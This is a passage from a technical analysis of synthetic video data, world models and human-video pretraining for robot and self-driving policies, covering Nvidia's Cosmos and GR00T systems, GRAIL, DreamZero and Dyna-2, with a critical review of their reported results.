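The improvements often don't match the subjects simulated, although *Cosmos 3* presents the results as each simulator improving different subjects. The robot dataset raised the robot score by 0.23, less than any other single dataset did, while the digital-human dataset raised it by 1.23. That looks more like random variation, or a general effect of further training, than a model learning about robots from simulated robots.

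The researchers also found in a numerical comparison that the synthetic clips differ greatly from the web video, and they conclude that the clips fill gaps in that video. But a clip could differ because it shows a rare event or because it looks unrealistic, and the comparison can't show which.

The experiment is only weak evidence against synthetic data for robots. It measured how good the generated videos looked and how well they matched the text. It did not involve a robot or train a policy on the videos, so a dataset that left these scores unchanged could still improve or worsen a robot's performance.

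### Where generated demonstrations go wrong

*Cosmos 3* acknowledges that "realism does not imply a reliable simulator". In a generated video, for example, a cup may stick to the side of a gripper that never closed around it, and a policy that copies the movement will fail to pick up the real cup. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned version of WAN2.1 scored only 65 out of 100 for physical plausibility on new behaviors, and the automated judges that gave the score sometimes make mistakes.

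Long tasks make this worse because each frame builds on the ones before it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious error in each second of video. A five-second video will be free of serious errors 77% of the time, but a thirty-second one only 21% of the time. Training a model on its own output can help by giving it practice at continuing from slightly wrong frames. Nvidia used this technique for the additional Cosmos 3 models announced in November in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026).

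The actions can be wrong even when the video is right. The inverse dynamics model has to infer three-dimensional movement from flat images, sometimes with the hand partly hidden. In the experiment on new behaviors, it had apparently been trained only on pick-and-place tasks, but it had to label ironing and vacuuming. If it underestimates the height of every lift by a centimeter, all 50 demonstrations of a task will contain the same error, and checking the videos won't reveal it because the error is only in the labels. Jang and colleagues did replay some of the estimated actions on a simulated GR1 to see whether they made sense.

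Video also shows very little about force. A gripper holding a wooden block looks the same whether it squeezes gently or hard. Cosmos 3's shared action format has the same limitation because it records where the gripper moved and how far it opened, but not how hard the motors worked. This may not matter for a light, solid object, since the robot's controller will apply whatever force it needs to reach the position. It matters more for pressing a lid shut or pushing in a plug. Closing a lunchbox was DreamGen's worst task, which fits this explanation, though one low score doesn't prove it.

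One way to reduce these problems is to use a conventional simulator for the physics. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two models in Nvidia's November release. In one, a simulator computes the contacts and a neural network only makes the camera images look real. The other predicts the images directly from 59 joint values. O'Shei considers the first far more reliable for checking robot policies.

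### GRAIL: ideas from video, physics from a simulator

*GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of simulation differently. The team, from Nvidia and the University of California, Los Angeles, used a video model to suggest how to perform a task, then had a simulated robot work out how to do it under the laws of physics. Docca reports that the paper was one of six finalists for the best paper awards at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning.

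The software starts with a 3D scene containing an object and a human figure with the proportions of Unitree's G1 humanoid. It renders the first image, and a video model such as Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, uses that image to generate a video of the figure picking up the object. The researchers generate a person instead of a robot because video models' training data contains far more people than robots, and because software for tracking human bodies works better than software for tracking robots.

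The software next recovers the movement in three dimensions. With ordinary video this takes a lot of guesswork, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Here the software already has the shape of the object, the size of the figure and the position of the camera. It estimates the paths of the body and the object separately, and these often don't match, so the hand may hover next to the object or pass through it. A second calculation adjusts both paths to fit the video, the known distances and the moments when the hand should be touching the object.

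Reinforcement learning then replaces the inverse dynamics model. About 65,000 simulated G1s practice in Isaac Lab, starting from the SONIC controller, and earn rewards for following the recovered movement, moving the object along its path and gripping it properly. The resulting actions have worked in the simulator, with forces that could hold the object. If the video contained a small physical error, the robot has to find a movement that avoids it.

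To test how much this preparation helps, Xie and colleagues had a simulated body copy generated movements with 20 everyday objects. The body and the object stayed close to the intended movement in 88.9% of frames with GRAIL's movements, but in only 24.0% with those from DAViD, an earlier method that also starts from generated video but has to infer much of the scene. The comparison gives a rough idea of how many plausible-looking movements fail in a physics simulation.

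A robot can copy body movements accurately and still fail to move an object correctly. In a test with 124 movements, SONIC without the additional training for objects copied the body most accurately of all the versions, but moved the object successfully only 39.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the full system. Success meant keeping the object within 20 cm of its intended path on average, which is a loose standard for something the size of an apple.

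The team generated more than 20,000 movements with 1,000 objects and 1,000 types of terrain. For the real robot, they trained a policy that uses a head camera on 200 generated sequences for each of five objects. The real G1 picked up these objects in 42 of 50 trials (84%), and five objects it hadn't trained on in 40 of 50 (80%). It succeeded every time with a cube, a tea box and a spray can, but only half the time with a lint roller. Another policy climbed stairs with 90% success.

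Nobody teleoperated a robot for GRAIL, so it is the best evidence that world models can help replace robot demonstrations. It still depends on data from people, including SONIC's motion capture and the footage that trained the video model.

The simulator also brings back some of the problems that world models were supposed to avoid. GRAIL needs a 3D model of every object, its results get worse when movement in the video is fast or part of the object is hidden, and the software discards what Xie and colleagues call a "non-trivial fraction" of sequences. The robot's hands can only open and close in preset ways, and a very different kind of movement requires further training. DreamGen's robots worked with towels and liquids. To do the same, GRAIL would need a simulator that handles these materials well and a way to track objects that change shape.

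## Varying and filtering recorded footage: the Physical AI Data Factory

When a world model generates a video from scratch, someone still has to work out the robot's actions. Re-rendering an existing recording avoids this problem because the robot or car logged its actions during the recording. Software can turn a sunny street into a snowy one while keeping every object in place, so the original labels can be reused. Nvidia's Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint relies mainly on this method, the most direct example of using computing power to multiply real data.

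In the blueprint, Cosmos Curator selects and labels footage, Cosmos Transfer re-renders it, and Cosmos Evaluator scores the results and discards the bad ones. OSMO schedules the work across a company's own computers and rented ones. Coding agents such as Claude Code can manage OSMO's jobs, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more*.

Curator cuts long recordings into clips, writes a caption for each and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. Engineers can then search millions of clips for, say, cyclists at night. AWS describes self-driving car developers using such searches to collect situations their current model handles badly. The choice of clips matters because every later stage copies the motions in them.

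### How the motion stays fixed

Transfer generates video from a text instruction, such as "a wet street at night", and additional inputs called controls, which include maps of every frame in a source video. A depth map gives the distance to each point, an edge map traces outlines, and a segmentation map marks the area each object covers. A blurred copy of the frame can also preserve rough shapes and colors. The source video can be a real recording or the output of a physics simulator.

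In version 2.5, described in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), additional layers process the maps and feed the results into the main network at four points, so the maps guide the video as the model generates it from noise. If the gripper touches the left side of a bowl in frame 40 of the recording, it should do so in frame 40 of the new video, and the joint angles recorded at that moment then still match the picture.

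The outlines in the generated videos scored 0.49 against the originals when the model received edge maps and 0.14 when it received only segmentation maps, where 1 means perfect agreement. Some disagreement is intended, since a new wood grain adds new edges. Tighter control keeps objects in place more reliably but leaves less freedom to change how they look.

For driving, Nvidia draws the control video from a 3D map, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians. Its researchers checked the labels by running detection software on generated versions of 1,000 real clips. Lane detection scored 0.637 on both real and generated video. For objects such as vehicles, average precision was 0.476 on real video and 0.394 on generated video, so the lane labels seem more trustworthy than the object labels.

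The same researchers also tested the method on a real two-armed robot. People recorded 100 demonstrations of it putting an apple in a bowl, and Transfer made five new versions of each video, changing the colors, tables and lighting but not the actions. The researchers then ran three trials in the original scene and three in each of nine altered ones.

| Training images | Successes in 30 trials |
| --- | --- |
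| Original recordings only | 1 |
| Originals with standard image changes, such as brightness and blur | 5 |
| Originals and Transfer's versions | 24 |

The robot succeeded in all three trials with a purple mangosteen instead of the apple, but in only one of three with each new tablecloth. The results are good evidence that re-rendering makes a policy less sensitive to appearance. They don't show whether re-rendering helps with new object positions, because the researchers kept the positions fixed within each test.

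### One left turn, 98 clips

Suppose a car records a ten-second left turn, and engineers request versions of it in every combination of five kinds of weather, four times of day and five kinds of surroundings, 100 in all. If the filter rejects three, the remaining 97 and the original make 98 clips, or about 16 minutes of footage. Every clip shows the same turn at the same speed. In general, *n* recordings with *k* versions of each and an acceptance rate *q* yield *n*(1 + *kq*) clips but only *n* motions.

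Transfer adds new appearances but no new actions. When MimicGen moves an object, it at least shifts the gripper's path to match, and DreamGen can generate behavior the robot never performed.

The recorded actions can also be wrong for the new conditions. A car traveling at 50 km/h needs about 14 meters to brake to a stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but about 49 meters on snow with a coefficient of 0.2. If Transfer covers the dry road with snow, the video shows a car stopping on snow in 14 meters. A driving policy trained on this clip could learn to brake too late, but lane-detection software can safely learn from it because the lane labels are still correct.

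### What synthetic footage adds to real driving data

The most detailed measurements come from *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project by Nvidia researchers. They adapted earlier Cosmos models to driving with about 20,000 hours of Nvidia's recordings, then generated seven versions of each real clip: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. An automatic filter discarded 3% of the videos. The table compares models trained on real clips alone with models trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, all tested on real footage.

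| Test | Real training clips | Real only | Real and synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane detection, F1 score | 2,000 | 0.532 | 0.566 |
| Lane detection in fog, F1 score | 2,000 | 0.524 | 0.572 |
| Vehicle detection, average precision | 2,000 | 0.299 | 0.337 |
| Vehicle detection, average precision | 20,000 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| Error in predicting the car's path (lower is better) | 30,000 | 1.307 | 1.202 |
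| Error in predicting the car's path (lower is better) | 135,000 | 1.026 | 0.980 |

Synthetic footage helped in every row of the table, but real footage helped more. Increasing the real clips from 2,000 to 20,000 raised the vehicle detection score by 0.160, about four times as much as adding synthetic clips to the original 2,000. For lane detection, simple image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness achieved about two-fifths of the improvement from synthetic footage, at much lower cost.

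With 30,000 real clips and 90,000 synthetic ones, the error in path predictions was 1.183, almost the same as with 50,000 real clips alone (1.182). The synthetic clips were therefore worth roughly as much as 20,000 additional real ones. The first 15,000 synthetic clips provided about two-thirds of the reduction in error, which suggests that further versions of the same drives soon add little.

Some results got worse with synthetic clips. On the robotaxi company Waymo's open dataset, one measure of vehicle detection fell from 0.446 to 0.439 when synthetic clips made up half the training data, though it rose to 0.459 when they made up a third. In the path test, the policy predicted where a car would go over the next five seconds of a recording, without knowing the car's route. It never controlled a vehicle, so the test didn't measure driving.

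Another of the project's results only partly supports "compute is data", because the synthetic footage saved expensive human labeling but still depended on real drives. Adding this footage to 1,000 human-labeled clips improved vehicle detection about as much as using 9.3 times as many real clips. The researchers generated it from the street layouts and traffic of 52,000 other real drives, so a company with only 1,000 recordings would have to get those layouts elsewhere to do the same. Carmakers with large fleets have an advantage because they have more drives to re-render.

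### Rare events and rebuilt drives

Ren and colleagues also tried to fix particular weaknesses. They searched unlabeled recordings for 1,000 clips of sharp left turns and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. They set aside 400 for testing and made 3,000 synthetic versions of the rest. Adding these to the training data reduced the policy's error from 0.774 to 0.692 around vulnerable road users and from 1.269 to 1.186 on left turns. The synthetic clips made up at most 2% of the training data, and the error on ordinary driving barely changed (from 0.920 to 0.923). This is an efficient use of computing power, but it still requires real recordings of the rare events.

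If nobody has recorded an event, its motion has to come from another source. In the project's software, a user can draw a new route through a mapped street, and a traffic simulator can move the other vehicles. Transfer can then make a child running into the road look real, but whether the child moves realistically depends on the person or program that planned the run. The published driving tests used layouts from recorded drives, so they don't show how well invented events work as training data.

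Nvidia's NuRec rebuilds a recorded drive as a 3D scene, using the same kind of Gaussian splatting that Yang and colleagues used for their banana scene. Engineers can then drive a virtual car in the next lane or move its cameras. Nvidia is connecting NuRec and Transfer to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so that developers can create new trajectories through rebuilt scenes and vary the weather. According to The Decoder, NuRec's users include the simulation companies dSPACE and Foretellix and the University of Michigan's Mcity test site.

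Reconstruction therefore provides some of the variety in motion that Transfer lacks. Ren and colleagues note that reconstructed scenes often have visible errors when the virtual camera moves far from the recorded path, and that their lighting and weather are hard to change. Other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements unless another program controls them, so if the virtual car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind it won't react.

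In mid-2026 Nvidia described tools that do more than re-render recorded footage. Its world model Cosmos-Dreams generates camera images in response to a driving policy's actions, and AlpaGym uses simulation to train such policies by reinforcement learning. The policy can then try actions that no recorded driver took, but it depends on the model to predict their consequences correctly.

### Two prompts

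On 18 November, Nvidia (2026) described a new version called Cosmos Data Factory, which a coding agent can run from two prompts. In the first, the user tells the agent to download the orchestration software, check the system for anything missing and set it up. In the second, the user describes the data they want. The agent then chooses among six skills, including searching, labeling and augmenting footage and running simulations, and does the job without further human instructions.

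Nvidia supplies five ready-made workflows that generate driving scenarios, vary the weather and lighting in videos, change the attributes of people or objects in images, create videos of rare events, and add defects to pictures of products. In one demonstration, the agent turns a single warehouse image into labeled videos of people falling. These videos contain new motion, but they are for a camera that detects accidents, so they need only the label "fall" and nobody has to infer motor commands from them.

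Nvidia reports that the new version assembles datasets up to 60 times as fast as traditional methods and generates driving scenarios at 1/45 of the cost. It measured the output on a server with eight GPUs. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *輝達推 Cosmos 數據工廠 實體 AI 訓練成本大砍逾四成* (2026) reports about 130 labeled driving clips per day at $2.66 each. That comes to about 1.5 GPU-hours per clip and $1.80 per GPU-hour, so the price probably covers little beyond renting the server. At that price, the 420,000 driving videos that Ren and colleagues made from their 52,000 drives would cost about $1.1 million.

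These figures show that variations have become easy to produce, but they don't show that a car trained on them drives better. The closest thing to a performance result comes from factory inspection, where unnamed companies using Cosmos reported a 24% improvement in recall, the share of real defects the system finds.

### Which adopters have published results

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands physical AI with communication and data processing infrastructure blueprints* (2026) names eight companies that had signed on by the day of the keynote: FieldAI, Hexagon Robotics, Linker Vision, Milestone Systems, RoboForce, Skild AI, Teradyne and Uber. None appears to have published a comparison of a model trained with and without the blueprint's data. IT Brief Australia attributes Linker Vision's gains, including an 85% cut in development effort, to a different Nvidia blueprint for searching and summarizing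 video.

Porsche Research has given the fullest public account of using the system. Gural and Joshi explain in *Voxel51, Nebius, and NVIDIA Power Porsche's Synthetic AV Data Pipeline* that Porsche's engineers search for scenes that strongly affect their model's performance. A vision-language model describes each scene, a second model varies the description, and Transfer renders the new versions. Engineers then review the videos that pass Evaluator. The article describes this workflow but does not measure its effect on driving, and it comes from Voxel51, which sells the search software.

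Wistron, which manufactures AI servers, wasn't on the March list, but Nvidia (2026) does report 5–20% better defect detection at Wistron's factory. Wistron also used Nvidia's Omniverse and PhysicsNeMo software there, so the figure doesn't isolate what Cosmos contributed. For now, the best evidence for the method comes from Nvidia's researchers rather than its customers.

### Grading with the same family of models

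Evaluator contains several kinds of checks. Nvidia's *Hallucination Checker Container* compares the moving areas in the original and generated videos to find objects that appeared or vanished. A small network described in Nvidia's *CWIP Overview* (2026) compares each driving image with its control map and marks objects as matching, extra, missing or wrong. Because these programs compare the generated video with a separate reference, they can catch a missing truck even if the picture looks convincing.

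Other checks use a vision-language model to judge whether the video looks like the requested scene. Nvidia offers Cosmos Reason for this and for writing captions. Version 2.5 of the Cosmos generator also uses Cosmos Reason to interpret its text instructions. If Cosmos Reason misinterprets "black ice", the generator may draw the wrong kind of road, and Cosmos Reason may approve the video because of the same error. Cosmos 3 combines the generator and the grader in one model.

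Automatic retries can let more bad videos past a weak grader. According to Nvidia's *PAIDF Augmentation*, the software can regenerate a rejected video from new random noise, up to a set limit, and flag it for review if it keeps failing. Suppose a scene always renders badly and the grader wrongly accepts 20% of bad videos. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that it will accept a bad video within five attempts.

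Teams can choose a grader from another model family. Nvidia's augmentation software uses Alibaba's Qwen models by default, and Ren and colleagues also filtered their driving videos with Qwen. But *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that independent graders are unreliable too. It compared the judgments of several vision-language models with human ones on 468 generated robot videos. The best model was right 74.4% of the time about whether the robot had completed its task, and combining the models didn't cancel out their errors.

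Nvidia describes a loop in which better models generate better synthetic data, which trains better models. Khose and colleagues found a case where a newer model did worse. In videos of a humanoid, Cosmos Predict2.5 made objects appear or vanish about twice as often as the older Predict2. Policies built with the newer model succeeded in 86.7% of simulated trials, compared with 95.5% for those built with the older one. The comparison involves only one pair of models, and the newer one made slightly fewer such errors in another robot's videos.

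The safest check is to train a model on the generated footage and test it on real recordings, as Ren and colleagues did. Their lane and vehicle results don't depend on whether Qwen rated the videos accurately.

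## Robot policies built on video prediction and human recordings

Simulation and re-rendering give a policy more training data, while a world action model (WAM) is meant to need less robot data. A WAM starts from a model that has already learned from video how things move, so it has less to learn from robot recordings. Nvidia's newest robot model, GR00T 2, works this way and can learn a new task from a handful of demonstrations. However, it also learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of egocentric video, which people record with head-mounted cameras while they work.

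### What predicting video adds

Pretraining on still images and text makes a vision-language-action model (VLA) good at identifying what an instruction refers to. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It can recognize the singer because of its web data and move the can because of its robot data. But a VLA can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data included that skill, because pictures and captions contain little information about how to pull a knot loose.

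A WAM starts from a video generator instead. Nvidia's explainer *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes a WAM as a policy and a world model combined. As the robot works, one network predicts a short stretch of video and the actions that would produce it, whereas DreamGen generated its videos in advance as training data.

Building a robot policy on a video prediction model could save robot data because the model can already predict roughly what a task such as untying a shoelace looks like. Robot recordings are then needed mainly to train the policy on which motor commands produce the predicted movement, and much of that training carries over from one task to another.

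A WAM can also learn from video that has no actions attached. For a robot recording, training minimizes

L = L_video + L_action

where L_video is the error in the predicted images and L_action the error in the predicted actions. For a video of a person, it minimizes L_video alone. A VLA predicts only actions, so it can't use such a video until software has estimated the person's movements.

It is less clear whether the robot has to predict future images while it works. *Ego4WAM* (2026) describes two designs. In one, the actions depend only on what the cameras show now, and in the other they can also draw on the predicted images. If the first works as well as the second, video prediction is useful mainly during training, and the robot can skip this computationally heavy step when it runs.

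### DreamZero

Ye and colleagues at Nvidia built DreamZero, a WAM with 14 billion parameters. They started from the video model WAN2.1, as DreamGen did. DreamZero receives recent camera images, the joint readings and an instruction. It then removes noise from the video and the actions together, as Cosmos 3 does, to produce 1.6 seconds of both.

While the robot carries out those movements, the network prepares the next ones. The software replaces the predicted images in the model's memory with real camera images, so errors don't carry over from one prediction to the next, as they would in a long generated video. The memory covers less than seven seconds, which is too short for a robot to remember which cupboards it has already checked.

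Speed was a serious problem, because a simple version running on one GPU took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The team split the work between two GPUs, reused intermediate results and cut the number of noise-removal steps from 16 to 4, which reduced the time to 350 milliseconds. A version called DreamZero-Flash needs only one step because it learned to choose actions while the predicted video is still blurry. Each prediction takes 150 milliseconds, so it can make about seven per second. On a table-clearing task, Flash scored 74%, compared with 83% for the four-step version and 52% for the original model limited to one step.

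Even Flash needs two of Nvidia's GB200 data center chips to reach that speed. Ye and colleagues note that VLAs can run at more than 20 predictions per second on consumer GPUs.

People collected the training data by teleoperating AgiBot's two-armed G1 robot for about 500 hours in 22 places, including homes, supermarkets and coffee shops. They did many different tasks, and the average recording lasts 4.4 minutes and contains about 42 small tasks. This variety seems to help. In a smaller experiment on easy pick-and-place tasks, a model trained on 500 hours of varied data scored 50%, while one trained on 500 hours of repetitive data scored 33%.

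The researchers compared DreamZero with two VLAs, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Both had already learned from thousands of hours of data from various robots, and the researchers trained them further on the same 500 hours. They ran all the tests on real robots, in places and with objects that weren't in the data. Each AgiBot score in the table comes from 80 trials. For the Franka arm, DreamZero learned from the open DROID dataset, and each score comes from 40 trials.

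| Robot and tasks | Measure | DreamZero | Better of the two VLAs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot G1, familiar tasks | Average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot G1, new tasks | Average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | Average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | Completed tasks | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new tasks for the AgiBot included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. DreamZero scored 85.7% at taking a hat off a mannequin. VLAs trained on the 500 hours without earlier robot data scored below 1% on the new tasks, so the video model seems to supply something that images and text don't.

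The advantage was smaller when the task had plenty of data. After further training on 33 hours of shirt folding and 40 hours of table clearing, DreamZero did about as well as the VLAs on those tasks. It was clearly better only at packing fruit, for which the team had 12 hours of data.

Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video rather than in the actions. When the model predicted the wrong movement, the robot carried it out. That suggests better video models will make better policies, and a version with 5 billion parameters did score only 21% on the easy tasks, compared with 50% for the full model. This benefits Nvidia, since larger video models take more computing power to train and run.

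### Where "twice as often" comes from

At GTC, Huang previewed GR00T N2, which was due by the end of 2026. Nvidia claimed that the model more than doubles the success rate of leading VLAs, according to *NVIDIA GR00T N1.7 goes commercial* (2026). The figure almost certainly comes from DreamZero, which Nvidia's researchers had published a month earlier with the same "more than 2x" result.

But DreamZero's twofold lead is in average progress, a score that gives partial credit. A robot that picks up the iron and then gets stuck still earns points. Progress of 39.5% therefore doesn't mean the robot finished 39.5% of its attempts, and saying it "succeeds twice as often" would overstate what the researchers measured.

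The only full success rates for new tasks come from the Franka arm. DreamZero completed 9 of 40 attempts, while the two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, completed 5 and 3. With so few successes, the gap between 9 and 5 could easily be chance. Partial credit may have helped the VLAs, which often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. So WAMs probably have an advantage on new tasks, but DreamZero still failed more than three quarters of its attempts, so it is far from useful.

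Better evidence for the design comes from Dyna Robotics, whose robots fold laundry and do similar work for businesses. Dyna trained its older VLA and an early version of its WAM, Dyna-2, on the same data, and the WAM succeeded 1.55 times as often across seven tasks. At customer sites that neither model had seen, 87% of the WAM's work met the production standard, compared with 46% of the VLA's. Both models met the standard nearly every time in Dyna's own building, so a test there would not have shown the difference.

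Not every developer has switched. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model the day after GR00T 2 was introduced, and it is still a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

### GR00T 2

In November, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 and released no model called N2. GR00T 2 is probably N2 under another name, because it is also a WAM and its planned December release matches the date Nvidia had given for N2. It differs from DreamZero in more than size, because Nvidia built it on its own Cosmos models instead of WAN2.1.

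易 lists three sources of training data: egocentric video, including the 100,000 hours that Nvidia has published; teleoperation; and 10,000 hours recorded by people doing tasks with a hand-held gripper. The third source shows tasks from a gripper's point of view without needing a robot.

The main test used 50 tasks that the robot had never performed.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
| --- | --- |
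| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 95% |

One demonstration cut the failure rate in half, and five cut it from 60% to 5%. According to 易, five demonstrations take up less than three minutes of robot data, and adapting the model takes about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. If this holds for most tasks, each new job would require almost no data collection.

Docca uses a different measure for the result without demonstrations, reporting that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. Completing 80% of tasks at least once is a much easier standard than an 80% average success rate. A robot with a 15% chance of success on every attempt would meet it with about ten tries at each task.

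Nvidia didn't specify in its announcement whether the 50 tasks ran on real robots. They probably did, since the announcement describes the demonstrations as minutes of robot data and the tasks as new to the "target robot", but simulated robots can produce demonstrations too. In a separate experiment on real robots, average progress across 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia increased the amount of human video in training.

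GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations by people or other machines. A robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper in 65% of attempts, although nobody had teleoperated the robot through that task. A different arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after training on demonstrations recorded with a hand-held gripper. In both cases, the model still needed general recordings of the robot's own movements to learn how the robot's body worked.

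Speed has also become less of a problem. A version called GR00T 2 Turbo predicts actions in about 124 milliseconds on the Jetson Thor computer inside a Unitree G1, so it doesn't need a data center chip.

These results are the best evidence so far that a robot can learn new tasks with very little data of its own. But the total amount of robot data went up, since GR00T 2 learned from 47 times as much teleoperation as DreamZero. GR00T 2's customers may need only three minutes of data per task because Nvidia had already recorded 23,500 hours.

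### What ten times more human video buys

Nvidia's researchers measured the value of human video in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which used a VLA rather than a WAM. They collected 20,854 hours of egocentric video. Software tracked the camera and the wearer's hands in each video, then converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. The estimates are noisy, but they give a VLA actions to learn from. A version trained only on wrist movements, without finger data, did poorly and often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early.

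The team trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted people's hand movements in new videos. The error followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then become negative above about 3,000 hours, so the unit must be thousands of hours. Each tenfold increase lowers the error by 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours therefore cuts it from 0.024 to 0.017.

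The formula fits the five points almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate it, and it can't hold indefinitely, because the error would reach zero at about three million hours.

They also tested the models on a real robot with five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. After the models trained on 100 robot demonstrations per task (20 for rolling up a shirt), their average completion score, which includes partial credit, rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of human video to 71% with 20,000. If every tenfold increase in video raised the score equally, each one added about 32 percentage points.

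Nvidia (2026) trained GR00T N1.7, which it released in April, on the same 20,854 hours. It had trained the previous version on a few thousand hours of teleoperation. Nvidia calls the result the first scaling law for robot dexterity.

Dyna Robotics extended the experiment to a million hours. It trained Dyna-2 on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of human video, keeping the same mix of sources each time. There was no robot data at this stage. The company then measured how well each version predicted the actions in recordings of 39 robot tasks, and fitted a power law:

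E = 0.306 · D^−0.0713

Here E is the average squared error and D is the amount of video in hours. Ten times as much video multiplies the error by 10^−0.0713, or 0.85, a 15% reduction. By this formula, halving the error takes about 17,000 times as much video. For predicting human movements, the exponent is only −0.0184, so ten times as much video reduces the error by 4%.

Small improvements in prediction can still make a large difference to a robot's performance. Dyna trained each version on up to 10 hours of robot data for each of 14 tasks and tested it on physical robots. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports the same scores as the last column here.

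| Human video | Error in predicting robot actions | Average score on 14 robot tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours | 0.180 | 20% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.174 | 28% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.124 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 0.117 | 53% |

Each tenfold increase added 11 points on average, about a third of the gain in EgoScale, though the tasks and robots were different. In the table, most of the fall in error came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and the last 900,000 hours lowered it by only 6%. That looks less smooth than the claim in Dyna Robotics (2026) that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour.

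One task also accounts for most of the final gain in score. No version trained on 100,000 hours or less turned the key of a lockbox, but the largest version did it 90% of the time. If all 14 tasks count equally, this one contributed more than six of the last eight points, and the other 13 improved by about two points on average. Some skills may appear suddenly once a model has seen enough video, which would make the extra hours very valuable, but one task isn't enough to establish that.

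Dyna's most useful finding for the WAM argument is that adding video without action labels reduced a model's error on robot actions. The company kept the amount of human video with estimated actions at 50,000 hours and added another 50,000 hours from which the model only had to predict images. The error on robot actions fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human actions didn't improve. Predicting video apparently helps a model apply what it learned from people to a robot's body. The gain was much smaller when the model already had more data. With 250,000 hours of labeled video, adding 750,000 hours of unlabeled video lowered the error from 0.10 to 0.084.

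Dyna-2 also suggests that a robot doesn't have to predict the future as it works. Its action network never takes predicted images as input, so the model doesn't need to generate video on the robot, and the benefit of video prediction comes from training.

DreamZero had given an early sign that plain video can help. The team filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine of the new tasks and used the recordings without any action data. The robot's average progress on the tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points, that difference could be due to chance, but Dyna's results make a real improvement more believable.

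### Can a general-purpose model control a robot?

General-purpose AI models may offer another way to avoid collecting robot data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots zero-shot, on basic tasks that nobody trained it to do, but it had learned from robot data. According to Vedder, Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on both egocentric video and teleoperation data, and he credits its ability to that training. It is therefore misleading, if not wrong, to describe this as control without robot-specific training, as people sometimes do.

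易 reports that in a study Nvidia published in October 2026, Astra, working through an agent framework, completed 74.8% of the simulated tasks in RoboLab. Cosmos 3's policy had completed 39.7%. Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, which is too slow to catch a cup that starts to slip. At that rate, a job with 20 steps would take more than six minutes.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released the same day Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Its predecessor scored 27.6% and Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic also showed Fable 5.2 using real robots to open a bottle and handle a Rubik's Cube, but gave no success rates. Given such fast progress, robots may not always need specialized models.

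For now, the two kinds of model work well together. Nvidia had a general reasoning model plan the work and check the results while GR00T 2 made the movements. When a part fell, the reasoning model could call on other tools to fix the problem and continue. In tests with three kinds of toy, the combination completed 97% to 98% of assemblies, compared with 71% to 84% for GR00T 2 alone. Here Nvidia used computing power while the robot was running, rather than to generate training data, and made the robot more reliable without more demonstrations.

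### Where the human video comes from

There was no internet-scale dataset of skilled handwork, just as there was none of robot data, so Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple made their own recordings for *EgoDex* (2025). They recorded 829 hours of people wearing Vision Pro headsets while doing tasks such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. The headsets tracked every finger joint. It was the largest dataset of its kind at the time.

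Little more than a year later, Dyna had trained on over a thousand times as much.

| Project | Human video | Robot data for a new task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EgoScale and GR00T N1.7 | 20,854 hours | 20 to 100 demonstrations in EgoScale's main tests |
| GR00T 2 | 403,000 hours | 1 to 5 demonstrations |
| Dyna-2 | more than 1,000,000 hours | up to 10 hours |

One person recording 40 hours a week would need almost 200 years to produce GR00T 2's video and about 480 to produce Dyna-2's. Computers can't shorten this by generating the activity, because the models are supposed to learn from it how people really handle things. But computers can make each recording more useful. Docca mentions an Nvidia model called EgoHand that reconstructs the three-dimensional movement of hands from recorded video, so software can now do labeling that once required special gloves or headsets.

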